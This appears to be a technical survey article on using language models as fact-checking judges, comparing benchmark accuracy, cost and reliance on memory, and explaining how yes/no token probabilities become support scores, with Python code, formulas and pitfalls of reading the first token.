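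Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leaderboard's averages as of 15 November, and they also ran a leading general model, which they don't name, on a sample of the test claims. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran two open general models on the full test set. The table combines their results:

| Judge | Type | Claims tested | Balanced accuracy |
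|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max (27B) | decision model | 29,320 | 79.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | decision model | 29,320 | 78.7 |
| nimble-v4 (9B) | decision model | 29,320 | 77.8 |
| Unnamed frontier model | prompted | 2,992 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 29,320 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | prompted | 29,320 | 75.6 |

The best prompted model and the best decision models are effectively tied. Hobbs and Hinson's commercial checker, which combines three models, scored 79.5 on the full test set, with a 95% interval from 78.5 to 80.5. That interval includes the scores of all five leading decision models. The two open general models are two to four points behind the leader, but Deußer and colleagues gave them no solved examples, and such examples helped most of the models that Seo and colleagues tested.

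The top average score on this benchmark has risen by only about two points in two years. The leader in 2024 was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, for which *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports an average of 77.4. Wrong labels, which Seo and colleagues found in many of these datasets, probably limit every judge's score. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, all the leading models score between 59 and 61.

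Judges with similar balanced accuracy can also make different mistakes. In Hobbs and Hinson's sample, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and rejected 79.5% of unsupported ones. The two decision models they tested accepted about 89% of supported claims but also about a third of unsupported ones. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found the same pattern in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, which tested Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. The models' balanced accuracies were 73.3 and 73.8, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28. For someone filtering a chatbot's answers, those 18 extra errors matter more than the half-point difference in balanced accuracy.

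### Cost and output

Checking the original test set of about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 (about $8.20 per 1,000 claims) and $0.24 with MiniCheck (about 2 cents per 1,000). In 2026, Do Rosario and Atef put the cost per 1,000 claims at $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8 cents for Jev, so a judge built on a top commercial model costs about as much per claim as it did in 2024. Prompting an open model can be far cheaper. Deußer and colleagues needed 17.4 hours on A100 graphics processors to run 346,009 requests through Qwen3.8-27B, or about three minutes per 1,000 requests, though most of the requests were shorter than a typical entailment check.

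The judges also differ in what they return. MiniCheck gives a score between 0 and 1, and Jev gives a probability. Open general models give token probabilities, from which Deußer and colleagues computed support scores. OpenAI's interface doesn't provide token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so a user who asks it for a yes or no gets only a hard label. If it is too lenient, the user can't correct it by raising the threshold, as they could with the other three. Unlike MiniCheck and Jev, a prompted judge can explain which detail is wrong if the user asks.

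### Verdicts from memory

A judge told to use only the source may still use what it remembers from training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave a model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and asked it to answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information" and cite the sentences it had relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that relied only on the source should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

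The next table shows the results on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The last two columns give the share of each model's original accuracy that it kept.

| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 56% | 32% |
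| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with deletions | 95.7 | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion exaggerate the role of memory. GPT-4o mini had cited only 70% of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence, so the rest were still in the text when the researchers asked again. Deng and colleagues also note that FEVER's documents often contain valid evidence that nobody marked. After four deletions much less evidence should remain, so the 22% for GPT-4o mini and 32% for Llama are harder to explain without memory. On SciFact, whose sources are scientific abstracts, the figures for the same two models after four deletions were only 1% and 7%. The models may remember less about scientific findings than about the subjects of Wikipedia articles, but abstracts are also short, so the evidence runs out sooner.

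Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy, but also the verdicts that changed least when the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues attribute this to memory too, but a simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning data contained only claims with their evidence present. "Not enough information" was never the right answer, so the model had no reason to learn to give it. When they added copies of the training cases with the evidence removed, the problem almost disappeared and accuracy fell by only half a point. MiniCheck's training data already includes documents with a crucial sentence missing, so the 89% probably doesn't apply to it.

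### What a judge has to see

Prompted judges do poorly on LLM-AggreFact when they rely on memory alone. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave 1,100 of its claims to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, once without the source and once with it. Balanced accuracy was 56.5 to 58.7 without the source, not much better than guessing, and 77.5 to 79.5 with it. The best judge without the source scored 19 points below the worst judge with it, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash.

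One of their examples shows why a stronger model doesn't help. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't settle the question, but one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, because the reply was careful and consistent and the error could only be seen by checking the passage.

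This may seem too obvious to need an experiment, but many evaluation pipelines give a judge a reference answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from news summaries, using Gemini Flash:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 55.2 | 85% |
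| The article | 76.9 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 61.8 | 70% |

Adding the reference summary to the prompt removed most of the benefit of giving the judge the article, even though the summary was correct. Two good summaries of an article can pick out different facts, and the judge seems to have treated anything missing from the reference as an error. On questions with one right answer, however, adding the reference answer to the source material raised balanced accuracy by about five points. So a reference answer can help a judge check a short factual answer, but a reference summary shouldn't go into a prompt for checking summaries.

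A judge that gets the wrong document may also report errors that don't exist. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one from another case, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the true source. Irrelevant text did much less harm when the true source was included. Mixing that source with up to ten other documents lowered the share of errors found by two to five percentage points. In another test, the judge received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. The simplest improvement was to number the source sentences and make the judge cite one for each error, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

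### Small errors in a mostly correct sentence

Even with the right source, a judge can miss one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence. Cattan, Roit and colleagues developed QASemConsistency, a method for finding such details, in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. A model turns each sentence into short question-answer pairs, each linking one event to one participant or circumstance. In one case, a summary mentioned "a man who died of measles", but according to the article, doctors hadn't established the cause of death. The method produces "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it doesn't. Even a claim as short as "The man died of measles" combines the supported detail with the unsupported one.

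Mixtures like this are common. In 3,098 details from summaries, biographies and search engines' answers, 27% of the events had both supported and unsupported details. Cattan and colleagues then tested how well few-shot judges and trained verifiers could check one detail at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Type | News summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
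| GPT-4o | few-shot | 75.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | few-shot | 70.0 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | few-shot | 65.8 | 76.5 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck (770M) | trained | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| TRUE (11B) | trained | 61.4 | 72.5 | 68.5 |

GPT-4o was the best judge on all three kinds of text, three to five points ahead of MiniCheck. MiniCheck did about as well as Gemma 2 9B, a model 12 times its size, even though MiniCheck wasn't trained on claims in question-and-answer form. Even GPT-4o misjudged roughly a fifth of the details, so isolating a detail doesn't make it easy to judge. The question format seemed to help. When a small model rewrote each question and answer as a plain statement, Gemma's balanced accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points. Some of that loss could come from bad rewriting, so it's worth checking a few of the rewritten claims by hand.

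Errors are especially hard to catch when the rest of the text copies the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the source. In summaries and long answers, their five judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. The judges also too often rejected supported claims that were worded very differently from the source. Both patterns suggest that the judges' answers depend partly on how closely a claim's wording matches the source.

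Checking the parts of a claim separately catches more of these errors, but it can also reject more supported claims. Of the 57 unsupported news summaries in AggreFact-CNN, one of Hobbs and Hinson's decision models caught 21 when it checked each summary as a whole. Their combined system, which breaks a claim into parts and uses up to three models, caught 33. But on WiCE, the combined system accepted only 71% of supported claims, compared with 88% for the single model. It often rejected fair paraphrases and claims with one trivial detail missing from the source.

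Verifiers that can't read a long source in one go split it into chunks and accept a claim if any chunk supports it, so they can reject a supported claim that combines facts from distant parts of the document. Godbole and Jia made the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck read long sources in chunks of 500 tokens. When splitting separated the words that a claim shared with its source, more than 10% of verdicts switched to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% switched the other way.

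### How closely judges agree with people

Three crowdworkers labelled each detail in Cattan and colleagues' data, and the majority label was taken as correct. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on news summaries, 0.78 on biographies and 0.67 on search answers. In an earlier project, annotators highlighted the incorrect words in the same kind of summary, and their agreement was only 0.35. That project also marked ten of the 74 summaries as fully supported, but the crowdworkers found unsupported details in them. On review, seven of the ten did contain errors, so people also miss small errors.

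Cattan and colleagues also compared the judge's overall scores with people's preferences. Annotators read 37 pairs of summaries by two systems, BART and PEGASUS, and rated which summary in each pair was more faithful to the article. The researchers then scored each summary by its share of supported details. The difference between the two scores in a pair correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.73 when people had labelled the details and at 0.54 when GPT-4o had. GPT-4o's scores therefore agree less closely with people's judgement, though with only 37 pairs the size of the gap is uncertain.

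### From single claims to whole systems

People often use judges to compare systems, such as two versions of a chatbot. Godbole and Jia tested how well five judges do this, using the human labels in LLM-AggreFact's validation data. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2 and 77.4, but they often rejected different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

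Prompted judges and trained verifiers could also misestimate error rates in opposite directions. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, while MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. The errors were larger for whole summaries, which fail if a single claim fails. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 18.3 points too low and MiniCheck's was 21.2 points too high.

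A biased judge can still rank systems correctly. Suppose it accepts 89% of supported claims and rejects 67% of unsupported ones, whichever system wrote them. If 90% of one system's claims are supported and 80% of another's, the judge will accept 83.4% and 77.8%. Its errors multiply the gap by 0.89 + 0.67 − 1 = 0.56, shrinking it from 10 points to 5.6. The better system stays ahead, but it takes more claims to show that the difference isn't due to chance.

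Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on eight datasets. They counted a pair as wrong if the judge found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and MiniCheck about 20%. But no judge found a system significantly better when the human labels showed it to be significantly worse.

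The ranking of systems is less reliable when a judge overestimates one system's error rate more than another's. On one set of news texts, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate of small systems, with about 7 billion parameters, by 7.3 points, but that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 0.8. A comparison between a small system and a large one would have exaggerated the large one's lead by 6.5 points. To detect this, a user needs human labels on a sample of claims from each system, because the judge's overall accuracy would not show the difference.

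## How do yes/no token probabilities become a score?

Computing a support score requires little more than the probabilities of the yes and no tokens at the position where the model gives its verdict. The user also has to decide which tokens count as yes or no and what to do when one is missing.

SCALE (Lattimer and colleagues, 2023) is an early entailment score based on yes/no token probabilities. According to *Memory-QA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), SCALE gives Flan-T5 the source and asks whether the source implies the claim, "Yes or no?" It then applies softmax to the logits of "Yes" and "No" alone, and the resulting probability of "Yes" is the score. *Memory-QA* used SCALE to check whether a model's answer implied the correct answer, with the model's answer as the source and the correct answer as the claim.

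### From log-probabilities to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the answer format, so that the verdict is a single token such as "Yes" or "No".
2. Run the prompt and request the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position.
3. Find the verdict position.
4. Collect the tokens that mean yes and the tokens that mean no, including variants with other capitals or a leading space.
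5. Turn the log-probabilities into probabilities, add up each set, and divide the yes total by the sum of the two totals.

If *Y* is the set of yes tokens, *N* the set of no tokens and *p*(*v*) the probability of token *v*, the support score is

$$s = \frac{P_{yes}}{P_{yes} + P_{no}}, \qquad P_{yes} = \sum_{v \in Y} p(v), \quad P_{no} = \sum_{v \in N} p(v)$$

The answer format matters because the two labels must start with different tokens. "Yes" and "No" do, but longer labels such as "inconsistent" and "insufficient" may both start with the token "in", whose probability can't distinguish them.

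If the prompt ends with "Supported:" and the model answers in one word, the verdict position is usually the first token of the output. But some models start with a line break or a quotation mark, so it's safer to search the output for the verdict. *ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) had models answer A or B to indicate whether a passage of a scientific paper helps to address a reviewer's comment. The software reads the last non-space character of the output. If that character is neither A nor B, the software looks for the last token that matches either letter once spaces are removed.

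One output can also contain several verdicts. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had models mark whether a text involves each of five moral themes, with a 0 or 1 for each theme in a single structured reply. Each digit has its own verdict position and its own probabilities. But the model writes the digits in sequence, so the second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit. If a user puts ten claims into one prompt, the scores may therefore depend on the order of the claims.

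Once the software has the list of tokens at the verdict position, the rest is a few lines of Python:

```
from math import exp

def support_score(top):      # top maps tokens to log-probabilities
    yes = no = 0.0
    for token, logprob in top.items():
        word = token.strip().lower()
        if word == "yes":
            yes += exp(logprob)
        elif word == "no":
            no += exp(logprob)
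    total = yes + no
    score = yes / total if total > 0 else None
    return score, total
```

Suppose the list contains "Yes" with a log-probability of −0.22, " Yes" with −3.2, "No" with −2.1 and "The" with −3.5. Their probabilities are 0.8025, 0.0408, 0.1225 and 0.0302. The yes total is 0.843 and the no total is 0.122, so the score is 0.843 / (0.843 + 0.122), or 0.873. The calculation leaves out "The", which is probably the start of a sentence such as "The source supports the claim".

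With only one token for each answer, the formula becomes simpler. Softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, and that sum cancels. With logits *z<sub>yes</sub>* and *z<sub>no</sub>*:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{yes} - z_{no})}} = \sigma(z_{yes} - z_{no})$$

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two logits are equal. In the three-token example from the first section, "Yes" had a logit of 4 and "No" had a logit of 2, so the score is σ(2), or 0.88, whatever the logit of "The". Log-probabilities give the same score as logits, because taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit and leaves the differences unchanged. Using only "Yes" and "No" from the newer example, the difference is −0.22 − (−2.1) = 1.88 and the score is 0.868. Counting " Yes" as well raises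 it to 0.873.

### The raw yes probability and the log-odds

The same list can also give the raw yes probability, without the division, and the *log-odds*, which are the natural logarithm of the yes total divided by the no total. In the worked example, the log-odds are ln(0.843 / 0.122), or 1.93. The support score is always the sigmoid of the log-odds, however many tokens each set contains.

The next table compares the worked example with two invented claims:

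| Claim | Raw yes probability | No | Other tokens | Support score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.843 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.87 | 1.93 |
| Claim A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Claim B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Claim B has the lowest raw yes probability but the highest support score. Half of the probability goes to tokens other than yes and no, perhaps because the model tends to open with a full sentence. The raw probability therefore reflects both how far the model leans towards yes and how closely it follows the answer format. Some systems still use it, such as RagVL, which Jiang and colleagues tested against their own system. RagVL asks a model whether an image is relevant to a question and ranks images by the raw probability of "Yes". Using the raw probability does little harm when almost all the probability falls on yes and no.

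Dividing by the combined probability of yes and no can also hide the fact that the model was unlikely to give either answer. If yes has a probability of 0.02 and no has 0.01, the score is 0.67, although the model would write something else 97% of the time. The Python function therefore returns the combined probability along with the score. In the worked example it is 0.966. Claims with a low combined probability are worth checking, because the model may have refused, started an explanation or misunderstood the format.

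*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about models that rate answers on a numerical scale. It criticises an earlier method, G-Eval, for not normalising the probabilities of the possible ratings, which sum to less than 1 because other tokens take some of the probability. But *TrustJudge*'s own formula, as printed, applies softmax to the probabilities when it should use their logarithms. With two labels, that would limit every score to between 0.27 and 0.73, and the worked example would score 0.67 instead of 0.87. A yes/no judge whose scores always fall in that range probably has this bug.

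The log-odds and the support score rank claims in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The log-odds are easier to read near the extremes. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 both look like certainty, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2, which are as far apart as the log-odds for scores of 0.5 and 0.91. Positive log-odds mean yes, negative ones mean no, and 0 is a tie.

### What to do when an answer is missing from the list

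Commercial services that return log-probabilities usually return them only for the most likely tokens, typically the top 20. If the model assigns "Yes" a very high probability, "No" may not be on the list. Published systems handle the missing probability in different ways.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, simulated a service that returns only the top 20 tokens. If only one answer is among them, their formula gives it all the weight, so the score is exactly 1 for yes and 0 for no. If neither is, they assign 0.5. If the model wrote one label and the other is missing, Basch and colleagues use the probability of the token it wrote. If both labels are missing, they count the call as a failure. They also retry replies that break the format, up to a fixed number of times.

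A third option for a single missing answer is to use the lowest probability in the list as a stand-in, since a missing token can't be more likely than the least likely one listed. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.97, "No" is missing, and the least likely listed token has 0.0001. The rules then give:

| Rule when "No" is missing | Score |
|---|---|
| Divide by what is listed (Gulati and Wunder) | 1 |
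| Use the written token's own probability (Basch and colleagues) | 0.97 |
| Give "No" the lowest listed probability | 0.9999 |

The own-probability rule can put claims in the wrong order. For example, a second claim might have probabilities of 0.975 for "Yes" and 0.02 for "No". Both answers are in the list, so its score is 0.98. This is higher than the first claim's 0.97, even though "No" was at least 200 times less likely for the first claim. When the model answers "No", its probability also has to be subtracted from 1, so a "No" with a probability of 0.97 becomes a support score of 0.03.

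Giving the missing answer no weight avoids this problem, but every claim with a missing "No" then gets the same score, even if the judge gave "Yes" a higher probability for some than for others. The stand-in preserves most of the ranking among these claims. It is only an upper limit on the probability of one token, and several spellings of "No" may be missing. Their combined probability, however, can't exceed 1 minus the total probability of the listed tokens.

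When both answers are missing, a score of 0.5 may not be neutral. If most claims score above 0.98, a claim with 0.5 lands near the bottom of the ranking, where someone will probably review it. If the user is averaging scores to estimate a system's share of supported claims, 0.5 is an arbitrary guess, and it is better to retry and then report any remaining failures separately. A retry with the same prompt and no randomness will usually produce the same output, so the user may have to reword the prompt.

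### How much do these choices matter?

Gulati and Wunder tested these choices in the most detail, but their models judged mathematical answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly to entailment. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each answered the problems in two test sets, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), then judged whether their own solutions were correct. This gave six combinations of model and test set, with about 1,300 answers per model for GSM8K and 4,500 to 4,900 per model for MATH.

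The first test compared exact matching of the answer tokens with a looser rule that counts every token starting with "no". In Gemma 3's vocabulary, the looser rule matches 765 tokens, including " not" and " November". The choice of rule hardly mattered, because words like "November" have almost no probability where the prompt calls for a yes or no. The largest difference in AUROC between the two rules was 0.001, for Llama on MATH.

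An entailment judge could be more sensitive to the choice between exact and prefix matching, because "Not" naturally starts answers like "Not supported" or "Not stated in the source". Exact matching ignores the probability of "Not", while prefix matching counts it as a no. The simplest solution is to print the 20 most likely tokens for a few dozen claims and see how the model tends to start its answers.

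The limit of 20 tokens mattered even less, changing AUROC by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations. "Yes" and "no" were both missing for at most seven of Gemma's 4,883 MATH answers, and they were never both missing in four of the six combinations. With a clear yes/no format, the choice between rules for missing answers affects few claims, but it could matter more if the model often breaks the format.

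A more ordinary error, an outdated file of token probabilities, turned out to be a greater risk. Gulati and Wunder's automatic checks of settings and software versions missed the file, but they found it by recomputing every score and comparing it with the value stored when the model gave its verdict. Their software also stops if the model, tokenizer or prompt differs from the one that produced the verdict, because any mismatch could shift the verdict position and attach the wrong numbers to an answer. Anyone who saves token probabilities and computes scores later can run the same score comparison with little effort.

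### Most scores lie close to 0 or 1

Support scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which is called *saturation*. In the six combinations that Gulati and Wunder studied, between 68% and 96% of the scores were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. For Gemma on GSM8K, 1,270 of 1,319 scores were in these ranges, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have changed at most 49 verdicts.

The scores can still be used for ranking, because those near either end differ from one another. Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K took 144 distinct values, and at most 64 answers shared the same score. Llama's 1,307 scores took 688 distinct values. When the researchers picked the lowest-scoring 5% of answers for review, no more than two answers were tied at the cut-off.

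The useful differences are often in the third or fourth decimal place, so scores shouldn't be rounded. With two decimals, every score of 0.995 or more becomes 1.00, and a large part of the ranking disappears. Storing the log-odds avoids this. Some ties will remain because models compute with limited precision. Across all the review sizes tested, the largest tie at a cut-off involved 56 answers. Gulati and Wunder average the result over every way of breaking such a tie. If the software instead takes tied claims in file order, the result can depend on how someone sorted the file.

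Saturation can also make 0.5 a poor threshold. If nearly all the supported claims score above 0.999 and many unsupported ones score 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 accepts both groups, while 0.995 separates them. A user needs labelled claims to find such a threshold, and has to search in fine steps very close to the ends of the scale, because steps of 0.05 would miss it.

### What a hard label leaves out

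Some tasks can't use a hard label. Basch and colleagues had to rank dozens of passages for each reviewer's comment, and a plain yes or no would have left most of them tied. In the task of finding the right paragraphs, ranking by Gemma 3 27B's yes/no probabilities put 57.6% of them in the top ten, compared with 48.9% for the best conventional search method. For ordinary checking, the disadvantage of a hard label is less obvious, but AUROC can measure it.

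A hard label is a score with only two values, so it has an AUROC too, and this AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Let *a* be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Now draw one supported and one unsupported claim at random. The pair is in the right order if the judge accepts the first and rejects the second, which has probability *ar*. The pair is tied if the judge accepts both, with probability *a*(1 − *r*), or rejects both, with probability (1 − *a*)*r*. Ties count as half, so

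$$\text{AUROC} = ar + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-r) + (1-a)r\right] = \frac{a + r}{2}$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, for example, 54% of pairs are in the right order and 42% are tied, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75.

Gulati and Wunder compared the hard label with the support score from the same judgments. The table gives both AUROCs for each combination, along with the share of scores within 0.02 of an end:

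| Judge | Test set | Hard label | Support score | Gap | Scores near an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.145 | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.291 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.152 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.220 | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.234 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.174 | 68% |

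The support score was better in all six combinations. Qwen's labels on GSM8K look little better than guessing, but its scores rank the answers better than those of any other combination in the table. They do so despite high saturation, with 96% of them near one end of the scale or the other.

The whole gap in AUROC comes from pairs that the hard label leaves tied. If the scores within each verdict were in random order, half of those pairs would be ranked correctly and the AUROC wouldn't change. The improvement shows that among answers given the same verdict, the correct ones tended to score higher.

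Part of the gap is also due to a badly placed threshold. Let *b* be the balanced accuracy at the best possible threshold, and let *J* = 2*b* − 1. At every threshold, the share of correct answers accepted then exceeds the share of wrong answers accepted by at most *J*. This limits the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}$$

For Qwen's AUROC of 0.873, *J* must be at least 0.496, so *b* must be at least 0.748. Some threshold would therefore have given a balanced accuracy of at least 0.748 on those answers, compared with 0.582 for the hard label. The user would have to choose the threshold on other labelled answers, and might not find one quite as good.

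Entailment judges probably gain less from using scores instead of hard labels. The leading general model that Hobbs and Hinson tested was right about roughly 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones. Hard labels from such a judge leave about 32% of supported-unsupported pairs tied. Ordering the claims perfectly within each verdict would raise AUROC by only 0.16, from 0.80 to 0.96. A moderately good order, with three quarters of the tied pairs right, would raise it by 0.08. That would still be worthwhile, and a user with a few hundred labelled claims can measure the actual gain by computing AUROC once from the scores and once from the hard labels.

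### Why one number is enough for yes and no

When a model rates text on a scale, its probabilities also give more information than the rating alone. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate summaries, dialogue, explanations and translations on five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100. The hard score was the most likely rating, and the soft score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Soft scores agreed better with human ratings in most of the runs compared. The comparison excluded runs in which a rank correlation was undefined, for instance because a model gave every text the same rating. Hard scores are more likely to be constant, so these exclusions may understate the advantage of soft scores.

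Liu and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the outputs of six judges. They measured the model's agreement with human ratings by Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and equals 1 when they match perfectly. The average correlation was 0.263 when the model received only hard scores, 0.310 with only soft scores and 0.367 with both. These figures describe only the combined judges, but they suggest that the soft score alone leaves out useful information on a rating scale.

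A judge's score can be the average of its labels' values, weighted by their probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that this average loses no information with two labels but usually does with three or more. Once the yes and no probabilities sum to 1, either determines the other, and the hard label follows from whether the score is above 0.5. But suppose a judge can answer "supported", "partly supported" or "unsupported", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Its average is 0.5 if it splits its probability evenly between "supported" and "unsupported", and also if it puts all of it on "partly supported". Someone reviewing the claims would want to know which it was, so a judge with three labels should report all three probabilities.

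### How many errors the score finds

AUROC covers the whole ranking, but a reviewer may have time for only a small part of it. Gulati and Wunder connect the two with an exact formula. Let π be the share of answers that are wrong, and *R*(*m*) the share of errors caught when people review the lowest-scoring fraction *m* of the answers. Then

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

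The left side is the share of errors caught, averaged over every amount of review from none of the answers to all of them. AUROC therefore weights the range from 80% to 85% as heavily as the first 5%, although few users will review 80% of their claims.

The share of errors caught is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there were. When 5% of answers were reviewed, the support score caught 26% of Gemma's 80 errors on GSM8K. Random selection would catch 5%, and a perfect ranking would catch 82%, because only 66 answers were reviewed. On MATH, the score caught only 8% of Llama's errors, but nearly half of Llama's answers were wrong, so a perfect ranking could have caught at most 10%. About four in five of the answers the score selected were wrong.

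The judge's internal state contains more information than these scores use. Gulati and Wunder trained a small network, or *probe*, to predict correctness from the model's activations at the verdict position. At 5% review, the probe caught more errors than the support score in all six combinations, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. On GSM8K, Qwen's probe caught 40% of the errors and its support score caught 31%, even though the probe had a slightly lower AUROC (0.858 against 0.873).

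The probe needs access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled answers, while the support score needs neither. When the researchers trained the probe on one test set and used it on the other, its AUROC fell in every case, and the support score beat it in five of six. The change of subject may not be the only cause, because the two test sets also differed in the models' numerical precision and the length limit on answers. The support score is the safer choice for a judge that has to handle new kinds of sources without new labels.

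## What makes the first-token score misleading?

The support score should depend only on the source and the claim, but other things can change it. The verdict may not appear in the token that the software reads. The model may favour one label over the other, or lean towards the labels of the solved examples. Two prompts with the same meaning can also give the same claim very different scores. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and other related tasks, because few researchers have tested entailment judges for these problems.

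### The first token may not be the verdict

Many evaluations compare the probabilities of the answer labels at the first token of the output. This score is misleading if the model starts its reply with something other than a label. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the most likely label at the first token with the answer the model then wrote, using multiple-choice questions and six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Many of these mismatches were refusals, since the labels still have probabilities when the model declines to answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama 2 7B.

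Reading the wrong token can make a model look much less accurate than it is. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 7B answered 50.8% of MMLU questions correctly in its written replies, but only 30.2% according to its first-token probabilities. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token. Llama 2 began with a space, so its answer letter was the second. Reading those tokens instead made the answers slightly more consistent when typos were added or the options were shuffled, but the written answers were still more consistent.

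A high first-token probability can be uninformative in recent models too. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics by forcing its solutions to start with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. The chat version gave nearly all the probability to one token, but solved about as many problems whichever token it started with. In the base version, which had no instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most likely token to 55.3% with the twentieth. The first token of a written solution is only an opening word, as is "Based" when a judge starts its answer with "Based on the source".

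Even when the first token is a valid label, it may not be the verdict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with the label "A" but chooses C. A yes/no judge can have the same problem if it writes "No part of the claim conflicts with the source", which starts with "No" but accepts the claim. Checking the combined probability of yes and no can reveal replies that start with other words, but not this error, because "No" may have a probability near 1. To find such cases, the user has to let the judge write past the label on a few dozen claims and read the results.

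A strict instruction to answer with only the label usually helps. In *My Answer is C*, stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models. *Prefilling* the answer, which means writing the start of the model's reply for it, is more dependable. When a chat prompt ends with a line such as "Supported:", that line is part of the user's message. The software then adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and the model can begin a new sentence there instead of giving the label. If "Supported:" comes after the marker, the model continues as though it had written the word itself, and the label is the natural next token.

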